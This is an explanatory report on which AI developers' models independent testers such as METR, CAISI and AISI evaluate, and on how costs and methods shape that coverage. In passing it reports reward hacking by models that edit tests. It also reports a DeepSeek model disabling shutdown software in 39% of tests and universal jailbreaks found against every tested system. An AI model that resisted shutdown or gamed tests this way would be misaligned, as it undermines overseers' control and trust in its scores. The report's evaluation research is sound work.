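# Which AI developers' models independent testers reach, and which they miss

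## What is independent comparative testing, and who does it?

Independent comparative testing means running the same tests, in the same way, on AI models from several companies. The organisation doing the testing belongs to none of those companies. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Much of the testing is for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously for long periods.

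An independent tester is an organization outside the developer that runs its own tests and publishes its own results. A tester has a test series if it applies the same tests in the same way to successive models, so that readers can compare the scores. The coverage of a series is the share of relevant models or developers for which it has a published result. No series covers every developer, and the gaps affect what anyone can conclude about which developers' models have dangerous capabilities.

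### Why developers' own scores are hard to compare

Developers also test their own models and usually publish some of the results at release in a document called a system card or model card. But each developer picks its own tests and settings and decides what level of ability counts as dangerous. So two companies can each report that a model fell below the level they consider dangerous and mean quite different things.

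The choice of tests alone can make a model look half a year more or less advanced. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Department of Commerce, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that DeepSeek had selected and reported, V4 looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. On a suite of benchmarks that CAISI had committed to before seeing results, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions (90% to 91%), but trailed it on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private (44% to 60%).

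This does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek set out to mislead, since public test questions leak into training data and good models score close together near the top of older tests. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because its remit includes assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries. But its comparison is more credible than a rival selection of favourable tests because CAISI committed to its test suite in advance.

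Test settings also affect scores. A model that has to act as well as answer needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, passes on its commands and returns the results. It also needs a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) improved only the scaffold and standing instructions for one leading model, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. CAISI says such differences in settings are the likely reason its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

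Developers' own numbers have some merit, because a developer knows its model best and can spend months getting good performance out of it. Outsiders often have days or weeks, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. An outside series of tests is therefore a better guide to how models rank than to the best performance each could achieve.

### Closed, open-weight, frontier, trailing

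People can use a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls, typically a chat product and an API (the programming interface through which outsiders send requests and pay per use). Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them. This difference affects risk as well as access. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and a developer cannot patch copies that other people already have.

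The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. A trailing developer is one whose best model is well below the frontier when it is released. Whether a developer counts as trailing can depend on who tested its models. CAISI's figures showed DeepSeek as a trailing developer in spring 2026, but this is much less clear from DeepSeek's own figures.

### From a model to a score

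METR, a nonprofit tester, describes its procedure in unusual detail, and other testers follow roughly the same order. The first step is choosing which models to test. METR tries to evaluate notable releases, gives priority to evaluations that inform judgements about autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity.

Then the testers need access to the model. They can test a publicly available closed model through its API. Testing an unreleased model requires special access controls and often some debugging of an unfamiliar interface. For an open-weight model, METR needs to find a company that runs it correctly and retains none of the data, because METR's tasks are private and would no longer be useful if they leaked. CAISI instead ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud-based chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that the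 model was configured correctly.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes trying a new model on a small development set of tasks, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. The scores come from a separate, larger test set, so that staff do not tune the set-up to the tasks that are scored. CAISI took a different approach to fairness in its DeepSeek evaluation, holding the scaffold and token budgets constant across models. A uniform set-up is easier to defend but may happen to suit one company's models, while a tailored one comes closer to each model's best performance, provided the testers try equally hard with every model.

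The token budget limits effort. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens, by its own weighted count, for PortBench and for its main cyber benchmark, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Testers also repeat each task because a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. METR makes six independent runs, and AISI's standard is ten.

Models sometimes get high scores without doing the task, for instance by editing the test or finding the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its runs for it with language models, with keyword searches and by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. Staff also check whether the model simply ran out of tokens.

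METR then turns the pass rates into a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For most tasks, the human times come from paid professionals who attempted them. METR fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is one half. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The 50% is an average over tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

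The last step is publication. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and its staff can vouch for the estimate, which may be long after the work began. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

### The testers

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. Donations fund most of its work. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies it assesses. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder listed this free access among its conflicting incentives. Besides time horizons, METR publishes assessments made with companies' cooperation, including an October 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

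AISI is a UK government organisation, founded in 2023, that focuses on risks to security. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has access to leading models before their release. Its trends report uses research into more than 30 systems to show the general direction of progress, not to compare named developers. AISI also helps fund METR, so the two are not wholly independent of each other.

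CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its published model evaluations carry the older initials. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some work still appears under partners' names, such as DualChem, a test of chemistry risk from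 the data company Scale, which is described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI and runs many models through public and private benchmarks. It takes grants and some commissioned work. OpenAI, for example, paid for the creation of problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, also a nonprofit, produces the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. It scores models on puzzle sets that it does not publish.

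SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that relies largely on philanthropic grants. It helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Some developers also run the test themselves. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial security company with venture funding. It tests models' hacking ability for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the public information about this work appears in the developers' own system cards.

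Fangcun AI is a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 behavioural evaluations, which tested whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. According to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. The rate was only 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

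### Dangerous capability and general capability

A general capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a prominent example, and CAISI built its own for the DeepSeek evaluation from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI borrowed the method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ). A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. On the published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which implies that GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds.

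An index of this kind can cover many models with little effort, because most of the questions are public, a program can mark the answers, and the statistical fit still works when entries are missing. Tests of dangerous capabilities, however, often need secret tasks and scarce specialists. For its chemistry and biology work, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each, recruited people with doctorates to provide a human baseline, and had some of the models' laboratory instructions tested in a real laboratory. A developer may therefore have a place on a general index but no result for biological or cyber risk.

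A model's general score can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but trailed it on the cyber benchmark, by an estimated 32% to 46%. General ability is an even poorer guide to safeguards. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on GPQA and its resistance to attacks meant to make it comply with harmful requests (R² = 0.097).

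METR's time horizon falls between the two kinds of measure. Its tasks are mostly ordinary software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but researchers use the result to judge how long a model could act on its own. Fangcun's tests differ from the others because they measure what a model tends to do rather than the most it can do.

### Who tested the model, and who published

A model has been "tested by an outsider" in the full sense when an independent body chose the tests, ran them and controlled publication. Fangcun's work on DeepSeek and CAISI's evaluation of V4 both qualify. Fangcun used the public API and says it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. METR's time horizons also qualify, with the reservation about free tokens, because METR does not accept payment for its capability evaluations.

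When a developer hires an outside tester, as Irregular's clients do, the technical work may be just as good. But the client usually decides which model the tester sees, and often which findings become public and in what form. The results cover one model and seldom form a series across competitors.

Other models have been tested only by their developers. This includes models whose testing was reviewed by outsiders. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and made recommendations, but OpenAI ran the experiments. Testing is also not independent when a developer runs SecureBio's questions on its own model.

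Some models have been tested but have no published result, and readers easily mistake them for untested ones. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to such models by codename. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. It has not published a report on each. AISI sometimes publishes a score without the model's name, as in its comparison of the safeguards on two "leading systems" released six months apart. Such a score is evidence about the state of the art, but it adds nothing to the public record of any particular developer.

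## Which developers appear in the main independent series, and which are missing?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies with named results in both METR's current time-horizon series and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment compares an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai with American and Chinese rivals. The table below covers 19 developers. METR has two columns because it replaced its task suite in January 2026. The dates in those columns are METR's publication dates. A dash means the developer has no named result in METR's data or in the text and tables of CAISI's assessment, depending on the column.

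| Developer | METR, current suite | METR, earlier suite | CAISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Dec 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Apr 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | – |
| xAI | – | Grok 4 (July 2025) | – |
| Meta | – | – | – |
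| Amazon | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek-V3 (June 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Alibaba | – | Qwen2.5-72B (June 2025) | – |
| Moonshot | – | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (safeguards and security only) |
| Z.ai | – | – | GLM-5.2 |
| MiniMax | – | – | – |
| ByteDance | – | – | – |
| Tencent | – | – | – |
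| Baidu | – | – | – |
| Xiaomi | – | – | – |

Eleven of the 19 developers have no entry. Four are large American technology companies (Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia), five are Chinese, and the other two are Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada. Models from a company with an empty row may still have been tested. According to Digital Watch, for example, CAISI has extended its testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but none of the three has a named score in the GLM-5.2 assessment. AISI has no column because its trends report does not name the models or companies behind its results.

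### METR's log, counted by developer

METR's dated log lists 22 models added to its time-horizon page between March 2025 and May 2026. This count assumes that the entry "Qwen models" means the two Qwen versions in METR's data, and it counts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max once, although METR entered it once for each suite. OpenAI made eight of the models and Anthropic six. Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba made two each, and xAI and Moonshot one each.

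The range of developers narrowed over that period. Of the 14 models that METR had added by 19 November 2025, six came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Moonshot. METR then added eight more: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. The last model it added from any other developer was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Eight models are too few to prove a policy of excluding other developers, and METR says its choice of models reflects both its priorities and its limited capacity.

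METR has also measured models that are not in the log. Two of them, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, have horizons of 86 and 75 minutes in METR's comparison of its two suites. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also missing from the log. *tdko's shortform*, a forum post, reports that METR "finally" tested it and found a horizon of only 39 minutes, against about 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Including these models would raise the counts for Anthropic and Google but would not add any new developer.

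On the same page, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as "some recent models" without time horizons. The list is incomplete, since it includes no models from Meta or Chinese companies even though METR has no current result for any of them.

Of the three omissions, Grok 4.3 matters most. METR has published results for other 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a reader can make a rough guess about Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But the only Grok model METR has measured is Grok 4, from July 2025, which is poor evidence about Grok 4.3.

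In early September 2026, the newest entry in the log was still Claude Mythos Preview, dated 8 May. In a separate June post, METR (2026) described running GPT-5.6 Sol on the current suite, but warned that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain results. The table therefore includes Sol, but Sol's score is less firm than most of the others. METR also added a report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, to its list of evaluation reports. Sol and Opus 5.5 both came from companies that METR already covered well.

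### Developers that METR measured and then left behind

When METR introduced its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old one. All 14 were OpenAI or Anthropic models. METR added the first Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, the following month.

METR's series has included models from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but the results for its current suite still include no Grok and no Chinese model. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg counts 26 models in METR's results file, the newest from April 2026. Three of these are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose scores METR carried over from the earlier suite. Of the other 23, 12 are from OpenAI, nine from Anthropic and two from Google.

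The absence of Grok 4 is odd because it was a leading model. On the earlier suite, METR estimated its horizon at 109 minutes, ahead of o3 at 94 and Claude Opus 4 at 86. The uncertainty was large (48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 for o3), so these estimates do not establish that Grok 4 was better. One of METR's general reasons for leaving out older models was that some were far from the frontier at release, but that is a poor explanation for Grok 4's absence. METR did not say which reason applied to which model.

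Alibaba's old result is even weaker evidence. The two Qwen models that METR added in June 2025 dated from June and September 2024, and METR has published no time horizon for any later Qwen model.

There is also no simple way to convert the old scores into new ones. On the new suite, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Applying either change to Grok 4's 109 minutes would be a guess.

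Comparing Chinese and American models on METR's tasks requires using the earlier suite. The forum post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* uses it to examine whether a cheap Chinese model could match an expensive American one by trying each task more than once. If a model has probability p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 51% with two attempts. By this calculation, two runs of the Chinese model were enough to match the American one in most of the post's pairings.

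After a commenter doubted that the attempts were independent, the writer checked the results task by task and accepted that the method was flawed. Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed on tasks beyond a certain length, while the American models could still complete some of them. Running Kimi again would not help much on those longer tasks, though it might on tasks that both Kimi and the American models could complete.

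This exchange shows how useful METR's detailed data can be, but the same check is impossible for any Chinese model released after November 2025, because METR has not published those models' runs.

CAISI has tested 2026 models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, so they are better covered than xAI and Alibaba. But CAISI's scores cannot replace the missing METR estimates, because two models with similar average scores on CAISI's benchmarks can differ in how well they handle long tasks. For example, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, for which METR estimates a horizon of more than six and a half hours. GLM-5.2 may not have the same horizon, and METR has not tested it.

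### Cooperation without a published score

METR also writes longer evaluation reports on some models, and these cover a different set of developers from its time-horizon series. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of these reports, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR labels 12 as partnerships, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement, and METR published the last of them in June 2025. Google, xAI and Moonshot have had models in the time-horizon series but have no reports on this list.

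METR can get much better access for its partnership reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software for outside assessors. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The reports on DeepSeek and Qwen were freer of company influence, but METR had no such help with them.

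Meta and Amazon have cooperated with METR but have no published score. METR names them, along with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and says that all five companies gave it access and tokens, as did xAI. METR does not say which models it could use, so it may never have run its time-horizon tasks on a Meta or Amazon model.

### CAISI's American comparators

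The main results table in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment compares Z.ai's model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests of safeguards and security also involve Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. So every closed model that CAISI names comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. In its notes on the test set-up, CAISI says it reached those two companies' models through cloud services, and it mentions no other American developer.

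CAISI's charts may also include models from Google or another American company, because CAISI used 35 models to fit its scale of overall capability and does not list them all in the text. A position on that scale would still be less informative than the named scores that OpenAI and Anthropic have on individual cyber tests.

CAISI's choice of comparators makes sense because it was measuring how far a Chinese model trailed the American frontier. It counts a model as part of a country's frontier only if the model scores higher than every earlier one from that country, and it fits its trend lines through those models alone. A Google or xAI model that scored slightly below OpenAI's latest would not affect the American line, however dangerous it was.

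This makes the assessment much better for comparing countries than for comparing companies. The named results show that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, but not whether GLM-5.2 was ahead of the best model from Google, xAI or Meta. That comparison would matter to anyone deciding which companies' models need close attention, because a company can be well behind OpenAI and still have a model that is useful to attackers.

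Another laboratory could not easily add the missing companies and compare them fairly. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their system-level safeguards (filters and monitors placed around the model) switched off. The public versions have them on. A Gemini model tested through the public service might refuse some of the cyber tasks and score lower.

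Some of the models CAISI included have incomplete results, so the amount of evidence per model can vary considerably even within a single report. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Its score on CAISI's other main cyber benchmark is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. Kimi K2.6 has no score in the main capability table.

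### AISI's pooled results

AISI's December 2025 trends report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its sample of more than 30 systems could mean wider coverage than METR's, but AISI names no models or companies, so readers cannot tell how many developers are included or how many models each contributed.

Many of the charts show only the best score achieved up to each date, so a company whose models never took the lead would not appear on them, even if AISI had tested all of its models. Other charts show several models. One has a separate row for each model's progress through a cyber range (a simulated network that the model has to attack), but the rows don't name the models either.

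It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI and Anthropic models were among the 30 in the sample, because AISI says it worked with "the top AI companies" to test their safeguards and mentions defences developed by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of progress. AISI also tested open-weight models, including on tasks related to self-replication, where a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, but the report gives no basis for a guess about Mistral or Alibaba.

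The lack of names is a particular problem for the findings on safeguards, because customers and regulators can't tell from the report which companies' systems were harder to break. AISI found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

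The pooled results show how quickly the best available abilities improved, so they still serve AISI's purpose of tracking general progress, but they cannot show whether a particular developer's model had those abilities.

The three testers' work described here gives little public information about individual companies in biology, and none of it scores a named developer's models on their ability to help make a biological weapon. AISI's biology results are extensive but omit names. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. CAISI's biology benchmark for GLM-5.2 measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a model could do badly on it by giving detailed nonsense.

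AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones also depends on other organisations' coverage. AISI put the gap at four months using a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, and at eight months using METR's time-horizon tasks. By the end of September 2025, METR's log included open-weight models from only DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. If another company's open model had caught up sooner, METR's data would not have shown it. AISI describes the eight-month figure as an upper bound.

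## How do money, staff time and priorities decide which models are tested?

The cost of putting a model through a test is roughly:

cost = (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + staff time

The part in brackets is the computing bill, which can be 70 times higher for one model than for another on the same test. This example uses July 2026 figures from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones" that is modelled on a company network, counts as one task. AISI makes its usual ten attempts and allows up to 100 million tokens for each.

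| Model | One run | Ten runs | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | about $850 | $0.85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | about $460 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about $12 | $0.01 |

The average prices are probably this low because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and developers charge much less for text the model has just read. Artificial Analysis assumes in its *Benchmarking Methodology* that seven in ten tokens are of this kind. AISI used each developer's advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bill for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek may have been higher or lower.

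AISI also has a set of 70 shorter cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At $15.17 per task, running Opus 4.6 on all 70 tasks would cost about $1,060. AISI does not specify whether the per-task figure covers all five attempts. If it covers only one, the total would be about $5,300. The harder tasks probably cost more.

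These are small sums for an institute with £66 million a year. Token prices don't decide coverage. METR's current series has nine Anthropic models and none from DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's tokens are among the cheapest and Anthropic's among the most expensive.

### Hosting a very large model

Token prices can hide the cost of hardware, because a company that hosts a model spreads that cost over many customers. A tester that needs its own copy of the model, for instance to keep its tasks secret, has to rent all the machines itself and pay by the hour, even while its staff are fixing bugs.

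Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and a high-end AI chip has roughly 100 to 300. A tester would therefore need between 10 and 28 chips just to load the model, and more to run it at a useful speed. Renting 16 of the larger chips at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost about $10,750 a week. By comparison, ten cyber-range runs on a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 cost about $460.

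Compressing the weights would reduce the number of chips needed, but it could also make the model perform worse. Testers who use outside hosts face the same risk. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Moonshot's licence may also limit the choice of hosts, because it requires some companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement.

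CAISI and AISI ran only selected cyber tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" (CAISI, 2026). Its overall cyber score therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than the other models' scores. The agencies did not explain the hosting difficulty. Their joint assessment came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so the obstacle may have been access to the model more than the cost of renting chips.

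### Staff time

METR runs each task six times, which adds up to about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Including set-up and the review of suspicious runs, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

For cheap models, this labour can cost more than the tokens. Suppose two people, each costing their employer $200,000 a year, spend two weeks on an evaluation. Their time costs about $15,000, which is 18 times the estimated bill for ten cyber-range runs with Opus and more than 1,000 times the bill for ten runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's low token price therefore does little to reduce the total cost of testing it.

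METR's output is consistent with a shortage of staff time. Its log lists 22 models, or about one every three weeks. More notable models than that came out over the same period, so METR had to choose which ones to test.

Testing the first model from an unfamiliar developer is likely to take longer than testing the next model from a familiar one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that runs AI agents through public benchmarks, shows why. Kapoor and colleagues found that companies' interfaces used incompatible formats for the same functions and that many agents worked only with specific models. Even with an established developer like OpenAI, a change to the API broke several scaffolds, and a library that HAL relied on did not initially support GPT-5's reasoning. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

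Once staff have solved these problems for a developer, testing its next model takes much less work. This gives testers a practical reason to keep testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even if other companies' models are riskier.

Automation can reduce the work considerably. HAL's shared software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once. But people still need to check the results. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes three errors in HAL's published results that outsiders found using public files, without running any agent. HAL's maintainers reproduced them and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks.

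Automation also does not guarantee that a test series will continue. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* page lists 26,597 completed runs and carries a notice that the team has paused adding new models.

### Frontier models cost more to test each year

The computing bill matters more for the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

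Both trends can occur together because better models are often larger and use more tokens. In the paper's example, tokens become ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, so the bill rises tenfold. The exact rates are uncertain because the frontier trend is based on only a handful of record-setting models for each benchmark, and the programming data are too sparse to establish that the price of a given score fell at all.

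Even at the low end of that range, with the cost tripling each year, a fixed budget that pays for testing nine frontier models this year will pay for three next year and one the year after. A trailing developer's new model, with abilities that the frontier reached a year ago, should be much cheaper to test. So although rising prices are a good explanation for testing fewer models overall, they don't explain well why testers would leave out trailing developers.

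HAL's testing costs can vary widely between benchmarks. Its first 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The average cost of evaluating a model was $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which tests whether an agent can use websites. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. These figures are approximate, and *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* points out that a program that accidentally counts a call twice will still produce a plausible cost.

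Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of HAL's Online Mind2Web tests because they expected the test to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on the whole project. They tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Gundlach and colleagues complained that private testing companies such as Artificial Analysis kept benchmark costs hidden or hard to find. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has reported the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model on its Intelligence Index. These figures would help other testers estimate their costs before choosing models, though long cyber tasks may use far more tokens than the index's questions.

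### Spending caps

Some testers limit their spending in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's benchmark of the same name, which consists of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, so testing one model can cost at most $20,400. The paper evaluates five AI systems, for a maximum total of $102,000.

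Expensive models can still be tested under a spending limit on each problem, but they can do less work before they reach it. Epoch AI has also made attempts with larger budgets, though it does not count problems solved that way towards a model's score.

ARC Prize's cost cap could exclude a model altogether. Its testing policy limits the cost of each evaluation on its semi-private puzzles to $10,000. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to a note there.

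But ARC Prize does not always apply the cap. In its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, all 12 published results cost more than $10,000 each, ranging from $17,332 to $49,791. Together they cost about $358,500 at retail prices, roughly nine times the cost of HAL's original study. In the post, ARC Prize does not explain the exception or mention who paid.

An earlier OpenAI model also went over the limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% within the $10,000 limit, and 87.5% for a version that used 172 times as much computing power. Both exceptions are OpenAI models, but both also set records, so they do not prove favouritism. They suggest that a tester may exceed its limit for a model that attracts a lot of attention. A less prominent developer with an equally expensive model could not count on the same treatment.

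ARC Prize also requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month, which excludes small developers even if their models are cheap. ARC Prize reasons that companies with many paying customers are under pressure to build models that work well in general, so they are less likely to tune a model to one benchmark. The rule is a reasonable protection against inflated scores, but it would be a bad rule for finding dangerous models, since a small company's model could still be useful to attackers.

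Smaller developers can use ARC Prize's community leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify the scores on it. A submission may cost up to $10,000 to run, and ARC Prize will reimburse up to $2,500 for each verified high score. According to *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, this gap is partly meant to encourage participants to make their programs cheaper.

### Models that need more tokens

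A token limit controls costs, but it can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose one model usually needs 60 million tokens to complete an attack and another usually needs 140 million. With a limit of 100 million, the first would usually pass and the second would usually fail, even though both can complete the attack.

Comparing models with equal token limits can understate what an attacker could do with a given amount of money, especially with a cheap model, because the attacker does not have to stop at the tester's limit. At AISI's average price, a billion tokens of DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $12, still much less than a single 100-million-token run with Opus.

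Epoch AI's dollar limit has the opposite effect. At the average prices in AISI's example, $300 would buy about 350 million tokens from Opus, 650 million from GLM-5.2 and 25 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek would almost certainly reach the 72-hour limit before spending that much. Because a dollar limit favours cheap models and a token limit favours models that use few tokens, testers would ideally publish scores at several budgets.

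AISI has some evidence that its token limit did not create the gap it found on shorter cyber tasks. For its main results, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

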